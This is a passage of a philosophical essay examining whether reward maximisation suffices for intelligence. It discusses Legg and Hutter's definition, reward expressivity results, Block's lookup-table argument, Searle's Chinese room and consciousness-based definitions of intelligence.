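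I think this is less damaging for an experimenter than it sounds, because she can name the machine before she tests anything.

Her result will still mean "more intelligent given these weights". But if one agent does at least as well as another in every environment she includes, no choice of weights can give it a lower score.

The extra weight the score gives to simple environments is a bigger problem for the reward claim. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or less. A forest with seasons, rivals and buried nuts surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so the score gives almost no weight to the rich environments that the reward claim is about. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance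 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A researcher who agrees could weight the environments by some other rule, as long as she stated it in advance.

### Intelligence as reward earned

Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of the rewards it earns across environments. "Agents that maximise this sum are intelligent" is therefore true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and no experiment could count against it.

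In TechTalks, Roitblat argued that the reward claim is circular, citing three statements from the 2021 paper: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and maximising reward is the measure of success. Together they amount to little more than "maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward". Roitblat compared this to a student in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

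The charge succeeds only if both halves of the sentence refer to the same reward. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that pursues one reward in one environment, but they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve "a variety of goals in different contexts". Suppose 0.9 is the most any agent could earn in environment 1 of the table. Agent A then maximises its reward there, but earns only 0.2 in each of the other two. So even if Υ defines intelligence, an agent that maximises reward in one rich environment might not have a high score.

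Roitblat also gives reasons to think the claim is false. AlphaZero's engineers gave it the rules of the game and a method of searching through moves, so it had more than reward to work with. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, because reward can only select among actions already available. These are fair objections to the conjecture that trial and error will produce intelligence in practice. But a claim that is true by definition can't be false, so these objections count against the charge that the whole proposal is circular.

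Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, compares the proposal to radical behaviourism, B. F. Skinner's view that an individual's genes and history of reinforcement explain what it does. Skinner's stimuli and responses correspond closely to the proposal's states and actions, and his reinforcement to its reward. Silver and his colleagues had pointed to internal state as the difference, but Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted that internal states exist, though they thought them secondary or irrelevant.

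He is probably right about the resemblance, but the resemblance doesn't show that the reward claim is wrong. The more serious problem is a weakness that critics found in Skinner's explanations. Roitblat recalls Noam Chomsky's example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would have to assume that something about the painting had brought a reward for that word before. If the person had instead said "crooked", "hideous" or "let's get some lunch", Skinner could have assumed a suitable past reward for that too.

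Glukhov describes a similar move in economics. The typical innovator can expect to gain very little, or even to lose, so someone who believes that innovators maximise reward can add "personal fulfillment" to the expected gain until the total is positive. Glukhov objects that we then cannot say what innovators are maximising, or how they know they are maximising it.

### A reward for every policy

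Finding a reward to fit some behaviour takes no ingenuity, because one recipe works for every policy. Take any policy π that picks a single action for each history, and define the reward as follows:

R_{t+1} = 1 if A_t = π(H_t), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, for a total of n over n steps. No agent can receive more, so π maximises this reward. An agent that departs from π even once receives at most n − 1.

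*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version of this for the standard setting, in which policies and rewards depend only on the current state of the environment. If a policy sometimes chooses at random, the recipe gives a reward of 1 for any action the policy might take. The policy still gets the maximum reward, but so does any other policy that takes only those actions.

A stone on a beach does nothing, whatever happens around it. If it receives a reward of 1 for each second in which it does nothing, it earns 3,600 in an hour, and no agent could earn more. The stone maximises its reward more perfectly than any squirrel maximises satiation. If the reward claim means only that intelligent behaviour maximises some reward, it is true, but so does the behaviour of the stone. No observation could count against the claim, because a reward can be defined in this way for any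 behaviour.

Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to show that no policy is worse than another across all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that does better somewhere, they build a "buddy environment" that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

One way to exclude the stone is to require that the reward be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A reward for doing nothing is no simpler than the stone's behaviour. A reward for getting food is far simpler than a list of everything a squirrel does in a year, so it helps explain what the squirrel does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures a policy against a distribution of possible rewards, instead of one chosen to fit. It also describes a causal approach, under which a system is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences. The stone fails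 that test because it would stay still even if it were rewarded for rolling.

### What rewards can express

For any single policy, the recipe gives a reward that fits it. An engineer may instead want a reward that makes several policies equally good and all others worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is sometimes impossible with a Markov reward, which can depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

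One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes exactly those four policies the best. A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and the engineer wants it to press a different colour in each room. Let r₁ and g₁ be the rewards for red and green in room 1, and r₂ and g₂ those in room 2. The two acceptable policies must both earn the highest possible total for a round trip, M:

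r₁ + g₂ = M and g₁ + r₂ = M

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives:

(r₁ + r₂) + (g₁ + g₂) = 2M

The totals in brackets belong to the two unacceptable policies, "always red" and "always green". Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies best therefore makes the unacceptable ones just as good.

Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share of sets that such a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. In the rooms example, the engineer can solve the problem by including the last button pressed in the state and giving a reward of 1 for each change of colour.

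Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and begin with four standard conditions from decision theory:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of a third does not change which one it prefers.
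- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a goal meets these four conditions, every history has a numerical value, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the value. A step that takes the history from 3 to 5 earns 2. But this reward may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. The two rooms violate this condition because the first step reverses the engineer's preference. After red in room 1 she prefers green in room 2, and after green she prefers red. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient, and they have a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

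Some sensible goals fail these conditions. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. Careful driving earns 1 with a margin of 0, fast driving earns 3 with a margin of −2, and staying parked earns 0 with a margin of 2. The firm prefers careful driving to fast driving, because fast driving breaks the safety rule. Now suppose it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to drive or stay parked. Driving carefully on half the days earns 0.5 on average, while driving fast on half the days earns 1.5 with an average margin of 0. The firm now prefers fast driving, which violates independence.

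*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a related problem with completeness. If some values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be compared, a single reward cannot express a goal that includes both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can express more, and can pick out any set of policies that don't choose at random. But when a kind of reward can fit more behaviour, we learn less from finding one that fits.

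None of these results refutes the claim of Silver and colleagues, whose equations allow the reward to depend on the whole history. They don't exclude the stone either, since a Markov reward can be maximised by doing nothing. They concern the older "reward hypothesis", Sutton's proposal that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. If that includes people's goals, circular preferences seem to be evidence against it. Bowling and colleagues answer that people may pursue a rational goal irrationally. That is possible, but the hypothesis is then very hard to test on human behaviour without another way to find out what people's goals are.

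Abel and colleagues raise the further question of whether reward can produce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior". Their theorems are about policies and histories, so they can't settle that question.

### Two conditions for a claim that could be false

The claim that reward is enough is empty if reward maximisers have the abilities of intelligence by definition, or if researchers can choose a reward to fit whatever behaviour they see. Researchers can avoid the first problem by describing the abilities without mentioning reward, and the second by fixing the reward before they see the behaviour. "Reward is enough" (2021) meets these conditions only in some places.

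Silver and colleagues list seven abilities: knowledge, learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. In their examples, they describe most abilities without mentioning reward. A kitchen robot has perception if it can tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and memory if it can recall where they are. But in a passage that Glukhov quotes, they describe language as producing complex sequences of actions in response to complex observations, to influence other agents "and accumulate greater reward". On that description, talk that brings no reward is not language, so the claim that language serves reward is true by definition. A researcher could easily avoid this by counting an agent as having language if a second agent can find a hidden object from the first agent's description, whether or not either of them gains anything.

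The kitchen robot also meets the second condition, because its reward, cleanliness, is specified before any behaviour. This rightly leaves the example open to objection. Glukhov objects that a robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family, but such a robot would still need a good deal of perception and planning. A better counterexample would be a robot that could keep the kitchen perfectly clean by locking everyone out. It would need no language or social intelligence, so the paper's prediction for that kitchen would be wrong.

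The pebble collector's reward is also fixed in advance, while the squirrel's is only a plausible guess about an animal whose behaviour everyone already knows. The paper's remarks on evolution are weaker still. The paper says that reproductive success "can be seen as one possible reward signal" behind natural intelligence, which chooses the reward after the result is known. If we treat reproductive success as a reward fixed in advance, the evidence is mixed. Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, followed by bacteria, although biomass is not quite the same as reproductive success. A defender could say that a plant can observe and do so little that its environment isn't rich in the relevant sense. That may be true, but the defender would need a measure of richness that doesn't depend on whether intelligence appeared.

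Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a researcher could run a test that meets both conditions. She would choose a reference machine, generate random programs to serve as environments, as Legg and Hutter suggest, and weight each by its length. She would then train agents to collect pebbles on a complicated simulated beach and test them in the generated environments. The results would support the reward claim if agents that collect more pebbles also score higher in those environments, and count against it if the agents' pebble counts keep rising while their scores stay no better than the simple table learner's.

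A tester who scores agents by the rewards they collect has to choose those rewards carefully. *On the universal definition of intelligence* notes that using external rewards means assuming that every subject will pursue them. An agent trained only to collect pebbles may ignore points for winning at chess, and would then score badly however capable it was. The tester should reward that agent with pebbles instead.

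## Block's lookup table

Under any behavioural definition, Legg and Hutter's included, two agents with the same policy are equally intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block tries to refute all such definitions with one counterexample, a machine that converses as sensibly as a person but that nobody who knew how it worked would call intelligent. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. The example matters for the reward claim because a machine built the same way could earn as much reward as any agent.

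### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block begins with the crudest behavioural definition, that to be intelligent is to pass Turing's test. Under this definition the test cannot be wrong. A person who failed because she had a fever would not be intelligent, and a program that passed by typing at random would be. It is better to define intelligence as a disposition to pass the test if given it. A single result is then only evidence of whether the system is intelligent.

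Judges are also unreliable. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program, about 200 lines long in one version, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because it responds in a machine-like style. Whether something thinks should not depend on how gullible its judges are, so Block drops them and asks only that the responses be "sensible". He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without assuming intelligence, but he grants the behaviourist the term for the sake of argument.

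Finally, Block replaces the disposition with a capacity. A disposition is what a system would do given some input, and a capacity is what it would do if it also had the right internal conditions, such as a wish to answer and working fingers. A calculator with a flat battery shows nothing when someone presses 2 + 2, but it still has the capacity to add. Block's revised definition is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

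### The older objections to behaviourism

Philosophers already had three standard objections to behaviourism, and the capacity definition survives all of them.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream will take what you offer her only if she believes it is ice cream and doesn't mind owing you a favour. So no list of dispositions can define her desire without mentioning her beliefs and her other desires. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, some who feel pain but never show it and others who show every sign of pain but feel none. A paralysed person can also be in pain and unable to do anything about it.

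Block thinks the older objections leave the behaviourist with a defensible position. A paralysed person still has the capacity to answer sensibly, even though she cannot use it. So does a clever person who plays dumb, and so does someone whose beliefs and desires lead her to keep quiet. The remaining objection is that something unintelligent might pretend to be intelligent. A person can fake pain without feeling it, but it seems that anything able to fake intelligence perfectly, whatever anyone said to it, would have to be intelligent. Block sets out to describe something unintelligent that could do this.

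A strict behaviourist might object that referring to internal conditions concedes too much. Block readily agrees, because he thinks the definition fails even with that concession.

### Aunt Bertha's machine

People can type only so many letters in an hour, so the number of strings of sentences they could type in that time is very large but finite. Some of these strings read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. Block imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, writing down all of these sensible strings. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

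The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour.

A more compact version stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible response to that, and so on. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, draws a small piece of such a tree. If the judge says that it is sunny, the stored reply is that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then admits to lying, the next reply is a joke about having passed the first part of the test.

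If the programmers have done their job, the machine can respond sensibly to anything, so under the capacity definition it is intelligent. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He does not think this is true of every program. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to her parents.

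A lookup table could also control a robot. Suppose the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Even a grid of 10 by 10 dots has about 10^30 possible pictures, but that number is finite, and so is the number of sequences of such pictures in a lifetime. In principle, programmers could store a movement for each sequence.

The idea is older than Block's paper. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) traces it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who wrote in 1956 that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition without thinking in the usual sense.

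### Jones and the Martians

Block denies that he is changing the meaning of the word "intelligence". We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, but he argues that our ordinary concept already allows a good performance to mislead us. His example is Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, using a method he found in a comic book. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second, then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and so on. Anyone who took Jones for a genius would change their mind on learning how he chose his moves.

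That is true, but a behaviourist can explain Jones without looking inside him. Without one of the grandmasters, Jones has no moves to copy, so his policy is very different from a real grandmaster's. Shieber compares him to an impostor who passes an identity check by forwarding each question to the real person and sending back her answers. The table is harder to expose because it depends on no one else during the conversation, and even its programmers never hear the questions.

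In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. So it is unintelligent because what it does with the question is too simple, not because someone else thought of the answer.

Block rules out one kind of process and leaves the others open, including those unlike our own. He imagines Martians with whom we trade, whose films we enjoy and whose papers we publish in our journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if two teams of engineers had made different choices. One team might have its machine reason directly in English sentences. The other might have it translate each sentence into a logical notation first, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules of inference. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians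 are intelligent.

Block can't say much about what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. But he doesn't need to say more to refute a behavioural definition of intelligence, just as you could reject a definition of life that included paper clips without having a better one.

### The size of the table

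Suppose the judge has only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The tree has 1,000 branches after one turn and 1,000,000 after two. After 30 turns, it has

1,000^30 = (10^3)^30 = 10^90

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so the tree would have ten billion branches for every atom. The number of branches would first exceed the number of atoms at the 27th turn.

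Real conversations allow far more than 1,000 possible remarks. Block roughly guesses that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that people say about 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10^1,500 strings. McDermott allows remarks of up to 500 characters and about 50 exchanges, and gets a tree with around 10^17,500 nodes.

A table uses memory in place of computation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of the multiplication tables children learn, which save them from working out each product. A table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million entries, while the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and work for numbers of any length.

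Block's main answer to the problem of size is that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist makes a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute it. Block adds that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, since its tapes could then fit into a space the size of a head. Programmers could also shrink the table by keeping to the 850 words of Basic English, or by imitating a person who gets bored and rambles. But he admits that these tricks only postpone the point at which the table becomes too large.

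Block's main answer works against anyone who claims to say what the word "intelligence" means. It has less force against Legg and Hutter, who want a measure that is useful for building machines and can accept a wrong verdict on a machine that nobody could build. Block considers this defence and replies that no one has given any reason to think a behavioural conception would help a science progress. That reply was stronger in 1981 than it is now, because reinforcement learning has since achieved so much by treating agents as policies.

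### Four replies

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, so he adds the condition that a system must respond sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This rules out systems that have memorised their answers. He argues that conversation alone can show whether a system meets the condition.

The first step is statistical. If three-quarters of the darts thrown at random at a board land on red, most of the board is probably red. Similarly, suppose a machine responds sensibly in at least 75 per cent of k randomly chosen conversations. If it could respond sensibly in only half of all possible conversations, the chance of its doing so well would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

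The second step comes from physics. Shieber estimates generously that the universe can store no more than 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of conversations that a table has to cover. That number exceeds 10^200 after about 670 characters, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A stricter limit of 10^120 bits lowers the figure to about 400 characters. This limit holds however finely matter divides, so Shieber also rejects Block's head-sized tapes. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) summarises a later calculation that a memorising machine could last no more than a few seconds.

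Shieber's argument depends on the judge asking questions that the programmers could not predict. A small table of stock answers can do very well if the judge keeps to the expected topics, and Shieber warns about such "cooked" demonstrations. But when the judge is free to ask anything, he shows convincingly that a good conversation is, in our universe, excellent evidence that the machine is not using a table. Block could accept that and still deny that intelligence consists in good conversation.

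Many critics of John Searle's Chinese room, another thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding, have replied that a compact program differs from a table. Aaronson (2011) reports their view in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that we could explain how so small a program handles so many conversations only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He declines to take a position, but he finds the view very interesting because how fast the resources a program needs grow with the length of the conversation would then determine whether it had a mind.

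Aaronson instead uses the table to argue that no theorem about what computers can never compute shows that they must fail Turing's test. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle follow it. Anyone who thinks computers must fail has to argue that passing would take too much time or memory. That would be hard to prove, and the brain looks like evidence against it, since about 10^14 synapses can manage conversations for which a table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

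In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. The machine's behaviour differs from a person's in at least one way, because its table runs out after an hour while a person can go on talking. Block had expected this objection and replied that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. Answering that people would go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never died already requires a theory about what is inside them, because it separates their language mechanism from their memory. If the table were long enough for a human lifetime, a tester could not find this difference in how long the machine and a person can talk.

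McDermott gives the boldest reply, that the table might be intelligent. He agrees that a table written by human scriptwriters would only relay their thoughts. But he imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately and is as intelligent as she is. A compiler, which is software that rewrites programs, can often make a program faster by working out some of its results in advance. For example, it could replace a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n with a list of answers for small n, such as 1, 3 and 6 for n = 1, 2 and 3. With unlimited space, a compiler could do this to the Aunt Bertha program for every possible conversation, and the result would be Block's table. McDermott finds no step in this process at which the intelligence disappears.

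The program's intelligence could have disappeared gradually, as a heap of sand does when someone removes it grain by grain. McDermott's compiler also raises a problem for his argument, because to fill in each reply it has to work through what the Aunt Bertha program would do in that conversation. If that program thinks, then much of the thinking seems to take place while the compiler is running, and the finished table relays it afterwards, much as it would relay the thoughts of scriptwriters. But McDermott does show that Block was too quick to judge the machine by its simple search procedure, because the table is also part of the machine and its contents are not simple.

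### Maximum reward without learning

A squirrel born with a complete lookup table would, by following it, get as much food as any squirrel could, in any winter. For every possible sequence of sights, smells and movements, the table would list the movement that leads to the most food in the long run.

This squirrel behaves as if it learns very well. If a rival robs one of its hiding places in October, it buries its next nuts somewhere else, because the row for that history lists that action. The only thing that changes inside the squirrel is its place in the table. Under a behavioural definition, it has memory, planning and social intelligence, so it is consistent with the claim that reward is enough. Under Block's definition, it has none of these abilities, so it is a counterexample to the claim, because it gets the maximum reward without any intelligence.

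"Reward is enough" (2021) avoids the counterexample by limiting what an agent can be. Silver and colleagues give the agent a "limited capacity determined by its machinery" and restrict it to a bounded set of possible systems. In their account, the world also carries on while the agent computes, but that condition alone would not exclude the table. If each turn had 1,000 branches, a machine could find the right one in about ten yes-or-no comparisons, so a tree-shaped table could be quick to use, at least if we ignore the distances signals would have to travel across something so large.

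Their argument that rich environments demand learning depends on the agent's capacity being limited, because an agent with unlimited room could store the knowledge for every life it might lead. Suppose possible lives differ in 20 independent either-or ways, such as Arctic or Africa. That makes 2^20, or about a million, different lives. An agent with room for a million plans could keep a table with a separate plan for each life. An agent that stored its knowledge in pieces, one for each alternative, would need only 40 pieces. With room for all 40, it could be born knowing everything and would only have to notice which pieces applied. With room for 25, it would have to learn at least some of the 20 pieces its own life required after birth.

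Whether an environment is rich depends partly on the agent. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions that can arise in play, and a cheap chip can store the best move for each. A beetle that could store only a hundred moves would need some kind of rule. Anyone using the reward claim to predict that learning will appear therefore has to state the agent's capacity as well as its environment.

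The table is a weaker objection to the paper's conjecture about trial and error. A learner that had filled in a billion rows a second since the Big Bang would now have about 4 × 10^26, a tiny fraction of 10^90. Reward could not have produced such a table row by row, so a learner that did well would have to apply what it had learned from one history to another.

### Is a limit on capacity still behavioural?

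Daniel Dennett suggested a similar limit in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper. On his amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on how the system works inside. He also found the condition unclear. If it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, people may fail it, since our brains may only delay the explosion long enough to get by. If delaying it is enough, some cleverly shortened table may pass.

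Block also complained that the amendment was ad hoc and that other strange machines would still satisfy it. One predicts what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, and another does so using a theory of your psychology. Perhaps neither needs an exponential search, but Block thought both were arguably unintelligent. Shieber reports that Block has since said his claim about the machine that uses psychology goes too far. Shieber thinks the amendment isn't ad hoc, because it captures precisely what is wrong with the table, which is that it has memorised everything.

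The size limit is purely behavioural if it applies to policies, but then it does not exclude Block's machine. It allows only policies that some system of modest size could carry out. Aunt Bertha's brain is of modest size and carries out her policy, so the limit allows that policy and therefore also allows a table with the same policy. To exclude the table, the limit has to apply to the machine. The definition is then no longer behavioural, because it treats Aunt Bertha and the table differently although they have the same policy.

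Silver and colleagues write that their paper "does not delve into the nature of the agent", but their argument about learning needs a limit on the machine. If they limited only the policy, an agent could follow it from a table and never learn anything. This is a small concession to mechanism, because an engineer can find out how many bits a robot can store without knowing what it does with them. And if Shieber is right about physics, no table of this kind exists, so in practice a behavioural definition and one with a limit on capacity would give the same result for every conversation partner we are likely to meet.

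An experimenter could also vary the memory limit. She could train simulated squirrels with the same reward but different amounts of memory, in a forest where the hiding places, thieves and weather change every year, and where a table covering every possible year would be far too big for any of them. Then she could test them in years unlike those in training. It would support the reward claim if the squirrels that ate best used the events of the autumn to decide where to dig in winter. It would count against the claim if a squirrel with very little memory came close to the maximum reward with a fixed routine that ignored that year's events. She would need only the squirrels' memory sizes and a record of their behaviour. Someone who shares Block's definition would also want her to examine the successful squirrels' internal workings, because knowing that they have no room for a table doesn't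 tell her what they use instead.

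## Requiring consciousness

An engineer could answer Block's objection by building a machine that works out its replies instead of looking them up. That would not satisfy someone who thinks that only something with experiences can be intelligent. On this view, two agents could have the same policy and even run the same program, but only one might be intelligent, because only one had experiences.

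### Jefferson's demand and Turing's reply

The classic statement of this view is Jefferson's *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Jefferson required the machine to write a sonnet out of real feeling and to know that it had written one. It also had to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused. He dismissed the mere signalling of such feelings as "an easy contrivance".

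*Can machines think*, an early philosophical paper sympathetic to Jefferson, quotes his remark that when people say wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". According to the paper, people usually use "machine" to mean something with no private life, consciousness, intelligence or will. But if the word excludes consciousness, "no machine is conscious" is true by definition, and we can't use it to determine whether a particular device has experiences.

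Turing (1950) replied that Jefferson's standard would also leave us unsure whether other people think. If no outward sign counts as evidence of feeling, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. Two people would each believe that they think and the other does not. People avoid this dispute by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than give up that convention.

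Examiners already use something like the game when they question a pupil aloud to find out whether he understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". A device that only played back a recorded sonnet could not answer such questions, but the machine in Turing's example can explain its choice of words. It has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that this wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

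Such answers would be good evidence that the machine understood the poem, but weaker evidence that it felt anything. In October 1949, at a discussion in Manchester that Turing and Jefferson both attended, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet suggested that the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. According to notes of the discussion, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing answered that he could do a sum on the blackboard either by consciously working towards the solution or by habit. If so, we can't tell from a correct answer which way he did it. In his 1950 paper he granted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question about machines.

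### Evidence about other people

We have evidence besides behaviour that other people are conscious, which weakens Turing's reply. Their brains are like ours and developed in the same way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists similar evidence for mammals and birds, including shared brain circuits and similar sleep cycles and responses to anaesthetics.

Block made this point in 2022, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that he knew a person when he talked to one, whether its brain was made of meat or code. Block replied that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and that we "would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant" (quoted in Pelczar, *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*).

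It is therefore consistent to accept a neighbour's sonnet as evidence of consciousness and doubt a machine's, because the neighbour shares our anatomy. But shared anatomy supports this inference only if anatomy matters to experience, and we learn that it does partly from what people tell us, for example when they wake from an anaesthetic. Those reports are behaviour, so Turing was right that we need some behavioural evidence.

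A language model's description of its feelings is weaker evidence than the same words from a person, because the model learned from human writing. Suppose that 95 per cent of conscious beings would describe a pain convincingly if asked, and only 1 per cent of unconscious ones would. A convincing description is then 95 times as likely from a conscious being as from an unconscious one. But if training makes a system give that description 95 per cent of the time whether or not it is conscious, the description is no evidence of consciousness. This problem would be much smaller for an agent that had learned only from reward and had never encountered human language, because if it began to describe inner feelings, it could not be imitating people.

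### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules would do nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

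The argument covers more than Block's machine, because the room could run any program, including one that copied every step of a Chinese speaker's thinking.

Searle claims that the room lacks "intentionality", the property that makes thoughts about something. A Chinese speaker who reads the character for rice thinks of rice, while the man in the room sees only a shape that he uses to work out which shape to write next. Someone could accept this argument without requiring consciousness for intelligence, because lacking intentionality is not the same as lacking feelings. In later work, however, Searle argued that a mental state can be about something only if it could become conscious, which brings him closer to Jefferson. He also held that brains are machines that think, and that any other thinking machine would need causal powers equal to a brain's.

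According to the "systems reply", the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Daniel Dennett, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, objected that the new powers belong to the larger system, and that nobody claims the man gains them. In the same way, Dennett said, he understands English but his brain does not. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't.

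The systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though none of her neurons does. If someone asked the man who had memorised the rules whether he understood Chinese, he would say no in English and yes in Chinese, and it isn't obvious that only the English answer counts. But the reply doesn't show that the system understands anything. Its defenders would need a theory of understanding to show that.

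Searle also observed that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that this example assumes its conclusion. A simulated calculator really adds, so the dispute is over whether simulating a mind is more like simulating a storm or simulating a calculator.

### Zombies

The philosopher David Chalmers is best known for a different thought experiment, the philosophical zombie, which is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It says "ouch" when it burns its hand and insists that it is conscious. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a zombie without contradiction, that zombies are therefore possible, and that the physical facts alone therefore don't guarantee experience. Critics often reject the step from conceivable to possible, because someone who knows no chemistry can seem to conceive of water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible.

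A philosophical zombie has the same policy and internal mechanism as its conscious twin, so it would earn the same reward. Only a definition of intelligence that requires consciousness could count the twin as intelligent but not the zombie, and no conversation or brain scan could reveal which was which.

But Chalmers doesn't think zombies exist. In his view, laws of nature link experience to the way a system is organised, so a zombie could exist only in a world with different laws. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis concerns intelligence in our world. If the zombie argument works, the link between organisation and experience is not a matter of logic, but scientists might still discover it, as they have discovered other laws of nature.

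### Does the definition block the science?

The objection to requiring consciousness runs as follows:

1. Nothing is intelligent unless it has experiences.
2. No observation can count for or against a system's having experiences.
3. Therefore, no training result can confirm or refute a claim about how intelligence arises.

The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. Even if intelligence requires experience, it also requires abilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that training by reward will produce the abilities, and a 10 per cent chance that an agent with those abilities would have experiences. Before training, she therefore thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent will become intelligent. If the abilities never appear, that chance falls to zero, which counts against the reward claim. If they do appear, it rises to 10 per cent.

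But it can't rise any further, because by the second premise nothing she observes can change her estimate of how likely such an agent is to have experiences. She could find strong evidence against the reward claim but never strong evidence for it. That would still be a serious defect in the definition, so both premises need examining.

### Theories that link experience to function

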